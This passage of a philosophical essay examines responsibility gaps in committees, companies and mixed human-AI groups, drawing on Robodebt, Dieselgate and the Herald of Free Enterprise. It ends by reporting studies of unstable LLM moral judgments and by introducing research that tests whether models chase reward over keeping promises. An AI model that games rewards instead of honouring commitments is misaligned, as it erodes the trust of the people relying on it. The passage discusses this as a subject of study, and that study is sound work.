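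List holds that some organised groups can be responsible, but he says it would be wishful thinking to assume this just because a responsibility gap is unwelcome. He credits Duijf with pointing out that one could instead deny that there is a gap, or change the standards for blaming individuals.

### Avoiding voids without a dictator

A hospital might try to design its procedures so that someone is always responsible. Braham and van Hees showed that this has a drawback they call fragmentation, in which the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it.

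They describe a committee that must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice study social choice, the theory of collective decisions, while Charlie is an econometrician. Each candidate gets one vote, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in his favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, since she could have voted for Charlie, but she isn't responsible for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

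The theorem is that any procedure which rules out both voids and fragmentation must have a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, some combination of votes would lead to a void or fragmentation, though not every committee decision does. The theorem also covers every feature of an outcome as something for which people might be responsible, including trivial ones such as whether the new colleague is bald. The proof doesn't need all of these features, so Braham and van Hees doubt that only the trivial ones lead to the problem.

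They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators, though this has some awkward results. In Florida in 2000, people who voted for Ralph Nader could have made George W. Bush's victory less likely by voting for Al Gore. On this account, Nader's voters are responsible for Bush's victory and Gore's voters are not, although most of Nader's voters had views far from Bush's.

In the hospital case, fragmentation would mean arguing over whether the lawyer's part in the approval was worse than the nurse's. That would make penalties harder to decide, but it wouldn't be a responsibility gap, because someone would still be responsible for each feature of what happened.

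### When people act in turn

Members of a committee vote at the same time, but a developer, a board and a night shift act one after another. In their article on sequential decisions, Jiang and Naumov hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This test is stricter than Braham and van Hees's, which requires only an option that would have made the outcome less likely.

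Letting people act in turn can close a responsibility gap. In one example from the literature, a dance team will be disqualified unless it sends a man and a woman in matching costumes to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own costumes in three colours. They choose without consulting one another and all turn up in different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. But if Ann chooses last and knows what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

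Having members decide one after another doesn't always make one of them responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose the board refuses to support an innocent prisoner. The board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might have refused too. The governor couldn't have saved the prisoner either, because the governor can't overrule the board. By Jiang and Naumov's test, neither is responsible for the execution.

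This looks more like a problem with the test than a real gap. The board could have made the execution less likely but didn't, and most people would blame the board if it had ignored good evidence of innocence. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, the board is responsible. Some gaps in this literature exist only because the tests for responsibility require the power to guarantee an outcome.

Finding the gaps in a complicated procedure is also difficult. If a logical formula describes the procedure, checking that it has no gaps is Π3-complete, and checking that it never makes two people responsible at once is Π2-complete. Experts believe that no algorithm solves either problem efficiently in every case.

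Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest looking for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose three factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides whether to dump its waste, then B, then C, each knowing what the earlier ones did. If A refrains and B dumps, nobody is responsible by the strict test. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, since C might have dumped, and C can't save them once B has dumped.

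But if B had refrained, C could have saved the fish and would have been responsible for killing them. B is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. If A dumps at the start, A has third-order responsibility. They prove that when agents each act once, in a fixed order, some agent is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed is never more than the number of agents. An everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviewed because the chair forgot to assign it.

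The idea is useful for the hospital case. If the board had installed the system so that no one on duty could stop a dangerous ranking, it would have second-order responsibility for the lack of anyone to blame. But the proof assumes that everyone knows which combinations of choices lead to harm, and in the hospital case nobody could have known. A board can also have good reasons for an arrangement that leaves a gap, so being responsible for the gap needn't mean deserving blame for the death. And it is odd to say that factory B, which poisoned a river, is responsible only for the fact that no one is responsible for the poisoning.

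### The "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer an impossibility theorem for groups that include AI agents. It concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another, for example when a doctor acts on a model's advice and feeds the results back to it. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility among the members of such a group:

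- **Attributability:** only those who helped to cause an outcome have a share of responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share is greater than the probability with which she could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They score each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two measures, how far it acts without human approval and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score in the smallest loop and *n* the number of people and AI agents in that loop. They argue that for some outcomes, no member of the loop can have foresight greater than 1 − *a*. The members' shares of responsibility then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

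In a loop of three members, this threshold is about 0.67. If the lowest autonomy score is 0.7, the members' shares of responsibility add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to nobody. In the medical example, where a doctor works with a diagnostic model and a treatment model, the lowest score is 0.175, far below the threshold.

The axioms already contain most of the conclusion. Completeness rules out any gap, and the Foreseeability Bound produces one whenever people can't foresee an outcome well. The proof doesn't use Non-Vacuity. Completeness and the Foreseeability Bound can conflict even without an AI or a loop. The Russian roulette player can foresee the other person's death with a probability of one in six. The Foreseeability Bound therefore limits her share of responsibility to one sixth, but Completeness requires it to be 1 because she is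 the only cause. Nobody would conclude that five sixths of the blame for this killing belongs to no one.

The theorem adds the claim that autonomous agents make outcomes hard to foresee, and the proof of this is doubtful. It moves from the premise that people know little about an agent's reasoning to the conclusion that they must think the outcome unlikely. But if a highly autonomous trading system loses money on 99 days out of 100, everyone around it can foresee a loss tomorrow without understanding its reasoning.

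Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 artificial groups, and the results matched the theorem. They acknowledge that the simulations test the model's consistency, not its fit to real systems. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation and organisation can combine to hide responsibility. From 2016 the government's online system compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, the recipient was asked to explain. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system could divide her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

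Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. The system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no work, and demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to. Before the scheme, an official would normally have looked into the mismatch and might have called her employer.

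In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis. It had collected about A$751 million.

In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the following year left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he had failed to make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also criticised senior officials who had reason to doubt that the scheme was legal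 and did too little about it, and it referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Three months earlier, the National Anti-Corruption Commission had decided not to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It reversed this decision in February 2025, after its watchdog found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

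Robodebt is a clear example of the problem of many hands. One department was in charge of the policy, another ran the system, and lawyers, ministers and programmers each dealt with a part of it. For years an outsider could see the harm but not who had known what. Responsibility was mostly hidden rather than absent, since several people had been warned and had the power to stop the scheme. The software did the arithmetic that officials had chosen, so no one could blame an unpredictable machine.

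An official who knowingly sent 433,000 people unlawful demands by hand would deserve severe blame. Many of those who worked on Robodebt knew only part of what was wrong with it, and the blame they deserve for their separate failures may still add up to less.

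## What makes an agent fit to be held responsible, and do companies qualify?

The members of Pettit's licensing committee may each deserve little blame for approving the unsafe system, but that doesn't mean the committee is to blame. Pettit's 2007 article sets conditions that any agent, whether a person or a company, must meet before blame makes sense. He compares them with the conditions for a serious sin in some Christian catechisms: a grave matter, full knowledge and full consent of the will.

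### The three conditions

Pettit holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets these conditions:

1. Value relevance: it is an autonomous agent, and it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. Value judgment: it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
3. Value sensitivity: it has enough control to choose on the basis of those judgments.

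A shopper who picks one of two identical boxes of soap powder lacks only the first requirement. She could compare the boxes and act on the result, but neither is better, so there is no wrong to blame her for.

Suppose a nurse injects a drug from a vial that the factory mislabelled. Her choice matters a great deal, and she would have stopped if she had known, but she had no way of knowing. Blaming her would mean faulting her for ignoring a fact nobody could expect her to know. But if the liquid was the wrong colour and she didn't look, she had access to the evidence, and her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

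A man with a severe compulsion to steal may know why he shouldn't take his neighbour's watch and take it anyway. He already accepts the reason a critic would give him, but he lacks the ability to act on it, which is the third condition.

For Pettit, a wrongdoer is fit for blame if she had the capacity to respond to reasons of that kind and failed to use it. The man need not have been able to choose differently with every cause of his behaviour unchanged. The capacity comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between a thief who can't resist stealing and one who could but doesn't. Someone who lacks the capacity entirely is exempt from blame, and someone who has only part of it has a partial excuse.

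List divides the same requirements differently. His first condition, moral agency, covers both making moral judgments and acting on them. A cat that kills a neighbour's canary can see the bird and is free to leave it alone, but it can't ask whether it should, so no one could give it a reason to do so. His second condition is knowledge. Lack of it excuses the nurse, and may also excuse someone raised by a sect to believe that medicine is poison. His third condition is control. A doctor who knows that her patient needs her at once and wants to go isn't to blame for staying away if she is stuck in a lift.

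List thinks control in turn requires that the agent has alternatives and that its own intentions make the difference to what it does, unlike in a reflex or a spasm. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the need for alternatives. In his example, a schemer has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him shoot a rival if he hesitates. Jones shoots without hesitating, for his own reasons. He could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems fully to blame. List accepts that the requirement for alternatives may need adjusting.

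### How a company could meet them

Pettit treats a company as an autonomous agent because, given the voting theorems, its views can't simply copy its members' views question by question. Such an agent will eventually face choices that matter morally, so companies easily meet the first condition if one accepts that group agents exist.

For the second condition, suppose the hospital's board considers closing the scanner at night to save money. One member proposes that this would be unfair to people who fall ill at night, and the board debates the proposal and votes to accept it. Under its own rules, the hospital has now judged the closure unfair. Pettit argues from cases like this that a group can form a view on anything its members can put to it and settle under its rules, whether by a vote of everyone, a committee's decision or an official's ruling. People make moral judgments in private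 life, so they can also propose them at work, and the group can then adopt them.

This establishes only what Pettit calls a remote ability. The licensing committee's rules didn't mention fairness. If the nurse had asked whether the system was fair to patients on blood thinners, the chair could have ruled the question out of order, and the committee could not have taken a view until somebody changed its rules. Pettit replies that few groups forbid themselves moral questions, and that society should not let people incorporate on such terms. His second point is a reason to make companies fit for blame, but it doesn't show that they already are.

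List thinks a corporation can find out what its actions will do at least as well as a person can, but the lawyers' warning about Robodebt shows that a large organisation can hold information its decision-makers never see. The condition requires only reasonable access to information, so an organisation that loses track of its own warnings usually can't use ignorance as an excuse.

The third condition is the hardest, because a company acts only through people. Pope Innocent IV argued in 1246 that the church could not excommunicate a corporate body, since it was only a fictional person, and Thomas Aquinas agreed that only individuals can act and become guilty. Pettit reconstructs the problem as an argument:

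1. Whatever a group does, individuals do.
2. Those individuals control what they do for the group.
3. A group and an individual can't both control the same action.
4. So the group doesn't control what it does.

Members give the group's orders as well as carry them out, so we can't solve the problem by treating the group as the one that gives orders. Pettit instead rejects the third premise, using the example of a closed flask of water that shatters as the water boils. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to start the crack. The boiling also explains the break, because it made some molecule almost certain to strike that hard. In Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the break, and the molecule implements the program.

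Suppose the hospital closes the scanner at night against its own judgment, and a technician is scheduled to lock the room at ten. If she refuses, the duty manager will send a colleague. The hospital controls whether somebody locks the room, while the technician controls only whether she does it, so they are responsible for different things. This is also why she can't clear herself by saying that someone else would have done it. The scanner would have been closed anyway, but she is still responsible for her own part in closing it.

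The analogy holds only if the organisation would find a replacement. A firm has no control beyond its founder's if he takes every decision and the firm would drop a plan as soon as he changed his mind. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim also raised a more general doubt about whether a higher-level cause can add anything when lower-level causes already produce the effect. That doubt applies to individuals too, because brain cells carry out whatever a person intends. List expects that any answer that preserves human control will also preserve a company's.

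### Being able to answer

Pettit calls an agent conversable if others can give it reasons, ask for its own, and expect the exchange to affect what it does. People often argue with companies, which they can't do with a flood or a cat.

In April 2017 airport security officers dragged a passenger, David Dao, off a full United Airlines flight because the airline wanted seats for its own staff. Critics said the airline had done wrong, and its chief executive apologised for having to "re-accommodate" customers. Critics rejected this apology and grew angrier, and a day later he issued a fuller one and promised a review. By the end of the month the criticism had led United to change its rules. It said it would no longer call the police to remove passengers except for safety or security, and would offer up to $10,000 to people who gave up their seats.

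United may have been responding to bad publicity rather than to reasons. One episode can't settle which, and people also apologise when staying silent would hurt them more. Better evidence would be whether a company changes course when a critic has a good argument but no audience. A press office that writes polite explanations doesn't make a firm conversable if the rest of the firm carries on as before.

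List considers the objection that a company's conversability isn't its own, because the company responds to reasons only if some of its members do. He answers that it doesn't matter how the company responds, as long as the reasons it is given affect what it does. This is plausible, but it means that a company can easily lose its fitness to be held responsible. If the one manager who reads complaints leaves and nobody takes over the job, the company may stop being conversable without anyone deciding that it should.

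### Is a capacity for guilt also necessary?

Pettit and List both assume that their three conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Pettit reasons that any agent who met them would intuitively be a good candidate for blame. Other philosophers add further conditions. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* includes personhood and consciousness among the conditions that people often propose for moral agency. The most common addition in the debate about companies is a capacity for guilt.

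Amy Sepinwall, who teaches at the Wharton School, argues that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, and that companies can't because they have no feelings. On this view, if the hospital's chief executive feels guilty about the woman's death, that guilt does not belong to the hospital. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* quotes her insisting that her position is no "blank check for corporate wrongdoing".

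*Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) accepts the requirement and argues that companies can meet it. As LeBar (2019) summarises their view, a full moral agent must be able to act freely and on moral considerations, and must also be capable of attitudes such as guilt and indignation. The company itself must have these capacities, not just the people in it. Björnsson and Hess extend an argument that defenders of group agency already use for beliefs. If a state counts as a belief because of its role in guiding action, then a state that plays the role of guilt can count as guilt.

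If the hospital had such a state, it might conclude that closing the scanner was wrong, not merely expensive. It would tell the families of harmed patients before any of them sued, pay them, reopen the scanner despite the expense, and for years give extra scrutiny to any plan that resembled the closure. If it did all this only while journalists were watching, its remorse would be insincere.

This is enough if blame demands only that the wrongdoer admit the wrong and put it right, which the hospital can do, but not if blame demands that the wrongdoer feel the victim's pain, which it can't. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, considers it a paradox that companies have the capacities needed to do blameworthy things but lack those needed to be targets of angry blame. He resolves it by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility. *Responsibility of Groups* likewise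 argues that a group that can act intentionally and make evaluative judgments is responsible at least in the sense of attributability, meaning roughly that its actions are its own and express its values.

Human cases don't show whether guilt is a separate requirement or just the usual sign that the other conditions hold. A surgeon who operates while drunk, knows that it is wrong, could have called a colleague, and feels nothing afterwards is surely to blame, but she may have a capacity for guilt that she didn't use. A person with no such capacity, as some psychopaths are said to be, may also be unable to respond to moral reasons, in which case he fails Pettit's conditions anyway. A weaker result may be enough for Pettit's purposes, because even if a company can only be criticised and made to answer the criticism, that gives the family more than they could get from a hurricane.

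### Who is Volkswagen?

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, grants that some groups are agents with beliefs and intentions but denies that large companies are among them. His main example is Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen engineers, directed by managers, built software that recognised an emissions test and made diesel cars look cleaner than they were on the road. Strudler asks which people make up the agent that did this.

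Strudler argues that if blaming Volkswagen means blaming its managers, it adds nothing once we have blamed them already. If it means blaming everyone who works there, most of those people had nothing to do with the fraud. They fitted windscreens or served lunch, and the managers hid the scheme from them. Strudler compares them to the enslaved crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. If the pirates agree to turn south and one turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck, nobody would say that everyone on board turned the ship.

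Pettit answers that employees commit themselves to living up to what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler replies that this commitment is very limited. A Volkswagen electrician accepts orders about wiring, but she could reasonably complain if her boss told her to serve lunch in the canteen, and she never agreed to take part in fraud.

List instead compares a company's members to a person's muscles and visual cortex. These parts contribute to what she does, but the agent is the whole person, and would still be even if one of the parts were itself an agent. On this view, a windscreen fitter could be part of Volkswagen without sharing in its decisions. But the same reasoning would make enslaved rowers part of the ship's agent, which is the result Strudler thinks absurd.

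The difference between the fitter and the rower is probably influence. Pettit concedes that some organisations consist of the few people in charge, with everyone else as hired hands. But in others, he says, ordinary members can object, vote or pass on a warning, and those in charge have to take that into account. Volkswagen is an awkward example for Strudler because employees' representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board. They had a say in how the company was run, though not in a fraud they didn't know about.

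A board can be a group agent too, since everything that Pettit says about a committee applies to it, and blaming the board as a body isn't the same as blaming each director again. This weakens Strudler's other point, that blaming management makes it pointless to blame the company. Strudler may have shown that the responsible agent is often smaller than the company, but not that it is only a set of individuals. Which group is responsible still matters for punishment. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. If the guilty group was a circle of managers, the company's owners paid for what somebody else did. Strudler concludes that the state should stop prosecuting companies.

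### Why blame the company as well as its members?

Someone who thinks that companies are fit for blame may still see no need to blame them once the guilty employees have been blamed. Pettit replies that the employees may have good excuses. They may not know, through no fault of their own, what harm their combined work does. Each may reasonably believe that he makes no difference, like a member of a firing squad who knows the others will shoot anyway. An employee might make things worse by stopping, like a driver in a line of speeding cars who would cause a crash by braking. Or employees may put so much pressure on one another that they are only partly to blame.

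If a loose crowd does harm in one of these ways, some of the blame falls on no one, but if a company does it, the company itself may be an agent that can be blamed. Pettit adds that if companies could not be held responsible, people could set one up to do something harmful and arrange the work so that everyone in it has an excuse.

A finding by the mining company Rio Tinto is a real example of what worries him. In May 2020 the company blew up two ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, one of which held traces of human life from 46,000 years ago. It did so against the wishes of the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. After a review, the board concluded that no single person or mistake was responsible, and cut three executives' bonuses. The three agreed to leave after investors and the public objected.

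An individualist can answer that people in organisations should meet a higher standard. If a manager knows that the work is split up so that nobody sees the whole, she has a duty to change how it is split and is to blame if she doesn't. This would close many apparent gaps, but not those where the managers inherited a bad structure, had no reason to suspect it, or tried to reform it and failed.

Pettit denies that blaming both the company and its employees counts the same blame twice. In his view, the employees are to blame for carrying out the plan, and the company is to blame for making sure that somebody would. But he also says that all members share equally in the company's responsibility simply because they are members, which his critics find unfair. The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh objected that this burdens people who have done nothing to deserve blame.

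The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Joel Feinberg's account of groups held responsible as a whole for what a few members do. Clans in harsh environments have long lived by such rules because their members depend on one another to survive. The US Navy sometimes cancels a whole crew's shore leave when a few sailors misbehave, which mostly damages morale. Outside close-knit groups, the practice conflicts with the liberal idea that people should suffer only for their own wrongs.

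*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants that companies are fit for blame but argues, against Pettit, that we shouldn't blame them, because doing so achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it and is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

Pettit replies to the complaint of unfairness that members have some influence, however small, and that it would also be unfair to let organised groups do harm with nobody to blame. This is persuasive for a partner in a law firm, but much less so for someone whose pension fund owns a few shares. A better reply may be that people can suffer from a penalty without being blamed. If a court fines the hospital, its patients and staff may suffer, but nobody needs to think that the cleaners did wrong. Innocent people also bear the cost when a company pays compensation, and few liberals would abolish compensation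 for that reason. The objection therefore counts more against heavy fines than against blame. The charge that blame is useless is harder to dismiss. Regulators can order a company to change, courts can make it pay without proof of fault, and prosecutors can charge individuals. These measures remove much of the incentive that worries Pettit, though none of them amounts to telling the company that it did wrong.

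### Treating an agent as fit before it is

Parents often hold a teenager responsible for things she can't yet reliably manage. They let her stay out late and say they will blame her if she misses the last bus, knowing that she may well lose track of time. Being treated as someone who can plan her evening helps her learn to do so. Pettit calls this a developmental reason for holding an agent responsible, and thinks it applies to groups. A company that expects blame for its failures has a motive to set up the procedures that would make it fit to be held responsible.

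He extends the idea to groups that are barely organised. A school may tell the pupils in a class that it will hold them all responsible for any bullying. A nation may not be an agent in the way its government is, but blaming the nation for what its government does gives citizens a reason to keep the government in check.

The developmental reason helps with a puzzle that Williams (2018) describes in *Regulation Enables*. If responsibility depends on the capacity to respond to moral reasons, then a company with second-rate executives and impatient shareholders that keeps doing harm and never learns seems less responsible than a well-run company that slips once, although its conduct is worse. Williams thinks we should ask how others should deal with such a company instead of whether it is "really" responsible. He suggests that holding it to a standard may help it develop the ability to meet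 that standard.

But this justifies treating a company as responsible without showing that it deserves blame. Treating companies as responsible may also fail to make them so. Williams notes that many companies see fines as a cost of doing business, so they pay and carry on as before. A teenager usually cares what her parents think of her, but it is less clear that a company without a conscience will develop one because people are angry with it.

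### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Pettit and List both discuss the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized within minutes just outside the harbour, killing 193 people.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but his orders also required him on the bridge before departure, and he left the car deck thinking the assistant bosun was on his way. The bosun was near the open doors but didn't shut them because he had never considered it part of his duties. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. He assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise, which the company's system allowed.

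A public inquiry under a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, found that the fault went much higher in the company. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. In 1985 one of the company's captains asked for a warning light on the bridge. A manager replied, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Within days of the disaster, the company fitted such lights to its other ships of the same type. Sheen found that the directors had never properly considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships, and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He also suspended the captain's and the chief officer's certificates.

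The case against the company looks strong by Pettit's conditions. The choice was plainly a moral one. The company knew about the earlier incident, so it had the evidence. It could take in reasons and answer them, as its managers did when they laughed off the request for a light, and it could act quickly when it wanted to. It seems to have had the capacity to respond to reasons and neglected to use it. But one could also read Sheen's findings as showing that the company had no working procedure for judging safety, and so failed the second condition. List concludes that a ferry company of that kind should never have had permission to run ferries.

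In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial judge accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But under English law at the time, a company was guilty only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not add together several people's failings to establish the company's guilt. In October 1990 the judge found too little evidence that any senior defendant had ignored an obvious and serious risk, and directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution then dropped the case against the other two.

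This rule favoured large organisations. In 1994 OLL Ltd, a small activity centre company, became the first company convicted of manslaughter in English legal history, after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director ran the business himself, so the court could treat his guilt as the company's. The more a firm divided up its work, the less likely any one person at the top was to be guilty.

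### The 2007 Act

Parliament replaced this rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The prosecution must show that the way senior managers ran or organised those activities was a substantial element in the breach. It can rely on what several of them did or failed to do, and no longer has to find one guilty director.

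A jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law. It may also consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices within the organisation were likely to have encouraged the failure. The manager's joke about the warning light would be evidence of this kind. A court can impose an unlimited fine, order the organisation to fix what went wrong, and make it publicise its conviction. The Act applies only to organisations, so prosecutors must charge individuals under other laws.

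The Act comes close to Pettit's idea that an organisation can be at fault through its own arrangements, but convictions have averaged about two a year, whereas the government had expected ten to thirteen additional prosecutions a year. Most of the convicted firms have been small or medium-sized. The first was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a company with eight employees, convicted in 2011 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. The court fined it £385,000, more than its annual turnover.

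Larger bodies have been harder to convict. In 2016 a judge stopped the trial of Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, the first health service body charged with corporate manslaughter, because there was too little evidence for a jury to consider. In 2025 a jury acquitted another NHS trust, North East London, of the same charge over the death of a young woman on a psychiatric ward, but convicted it of a health and safety offence. Critics of the Act had predicted this difficulty, because the people who make fatal mistakes in a big organisation are often several levels below senior management, and the prosecution still has to connect those mistakes to senior managers. A firm as small as Cotswold Geotechnical might well have been convicted under the old law, which required prosecutors to find one guilty director.

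## Could an AI system itself be held responsible?

If a company can be fit for blame, it is harder to insist that only humans can be. List extends the argument from companies to machines:

1. Companies and sophisticated AI systems are both intentional agents that aren't human.
2. Agency can run on different "hardware": biological in people and animals, social in organised groups, electronic in robots and software.
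3. Some companies can judge right and wrong, find out the relevant facts and control what they do, so they are fit to be held responsible.
4. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents an AI system from doing the same.

List calls a company a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and procedures, so on this view people who blame a company are already blaming an AI.

The argument shows only that an AI system could be fit to be held responsible. It won't persuade someone who, like Strudler, denies that large companies are agents at all. List says that whether a particular machine is fit to be held responsible is an empirical question, and in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short.

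### Members and designers

List concedes that a company is made up of people, so whatever it does consists of things they do, whereas designers only cause a machine to exist, and it can carry on without them. He thinks this makes the machine, if anything, more clearly an agent in its own right, and like Sparrow, he compares designers to the parents of grown-up children. Pettit needed the voting theorems to show that a committee's views aren't simply its members' views, but a trading system's forecast of the copper price is plainly not its programmer's.

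However, when the hospital's board judged that closing the scanner at night was unfair, it did so because one of its members had noticed the unfairness and raised it. A machine has no members to notice such things. If a company is open to moral reasons only because its people are, the comparison gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine.

List replies that a machine would just need a different mechanism. This is fair in principle, but it gives up much of the support the comparison seemed to offer. We know how a worry about fairness reaches a board, but somebody still has to show that a mechanism exists for a machine and that it works.

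Language models have a possible source of moral understanding, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument. If they have any grasp of morality, it comes from the people who wrote that text, who have no part in the decision.

### Groups that are partly AI

Many organisations will soon contain both human and AI agents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that Albania's government claims to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement. Storrs-Fox imagines in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors.

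Storrs-Fox assumes that present AI systems can't grasp moral matters. The future Boeing could still grasp them through its remaining human members. But he argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its grasp of moral matters to that act, so the company's culpability depends partly on where in the organisation those humans are.

Suppose AI agents do all the hospital's purchasing, and its human employees work on the wards and in the canteen. The employees know right from wrong, but nothing they know can affect the decision to buy a cheap and unsafe scanner. By Storrs-Fox's test, the hospital is not culpable for buying it. If a nurse sat on the purchasing team and could block an order, the hospital might be culpable.

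One might try to blame the human employees as a smaller group within the company. Storrs-Fox answers that they often won't form a group agent. A company's left-handed employees, for example, don't form one, because they have no goals and make no decisions as a group, and replacing all the right-handed employees with machines wouldn't change that.

He thinks well-arranged mixed groups could help close responsibility gaps, since the group could be culpable for what an AI member does on its behalf. He would therefore often require AI agents to act only as members of such groups.

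Others reject this idea. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, compares the AI in a team to a microscope, which contributes to a diagnosis without sharing the doctor's responsibility for it. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* also argues against holding groups of humans and robots responsible. The microscope is a poor comparison for an agent that chooses suppliers and signs contracts. But Storrs-Fox's proposal depends heavily on having humans in the right positions, and his essay doesn't specify which ones. A firm that replaces its staff with AI systems one at a time could stop being fit for blame without anyone noticing.

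All this would matter less if the AI members could supply the moral grasp themselves.

### Do current models make moral judgments?

Language models readily give moral verdicts and reasons for them. A moral agent's verdicts must also depend on what matters morally. Researchers can test this by changing a morally irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes.

van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave 129,156 judgments on different versions of these stories. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. A model might, for instance, excuse a man who skipped his sister's wedding when he tells the story himself, and condemn him when a bystander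 tells it. The verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases.

Those models are now old, and a change of narrator can be a legitimate clue about the situation. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study from October 2026, isolates a clearer fault in a model that practised moral argument and learned from rewards it gave itself. After this training, swapping the order of the options flipped the model's verdict in 6.6% of pairs of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But the training barely affected its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story. It sided with the narrator from both perspectives 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards.

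*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) similarly warns that a model may keep its stance when a tester paraphrases or reorders a question, yet change it depending on whether a proposal is worded positively or negatively.

A judge who agreed with each party in turn would not be judging the dispute. But instability alone doesn't disqualify an agent, because Pettit requires a capacity, which an agent may have and fail to use. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers' verdicts on moral puzzles changed with the order in which they read the puzzles.

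One result in *Consistency Is Not Validity* suggests that the untrained model already has some capacity for moral judgment. When it first saw four well-chosen examples, it sided with both narrators only 26.8% of the time. Four random examples didn't help, so the quality of the model's moral judgment depends on who writes its instructions. People also depend on good advice, but four examples rarely change so many of their verdicts.

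### Do their judgments govern what they do?

A moral agent must also act on its judgments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested what drives a model's behavior when keeping a promise conflicts with getting a high score.

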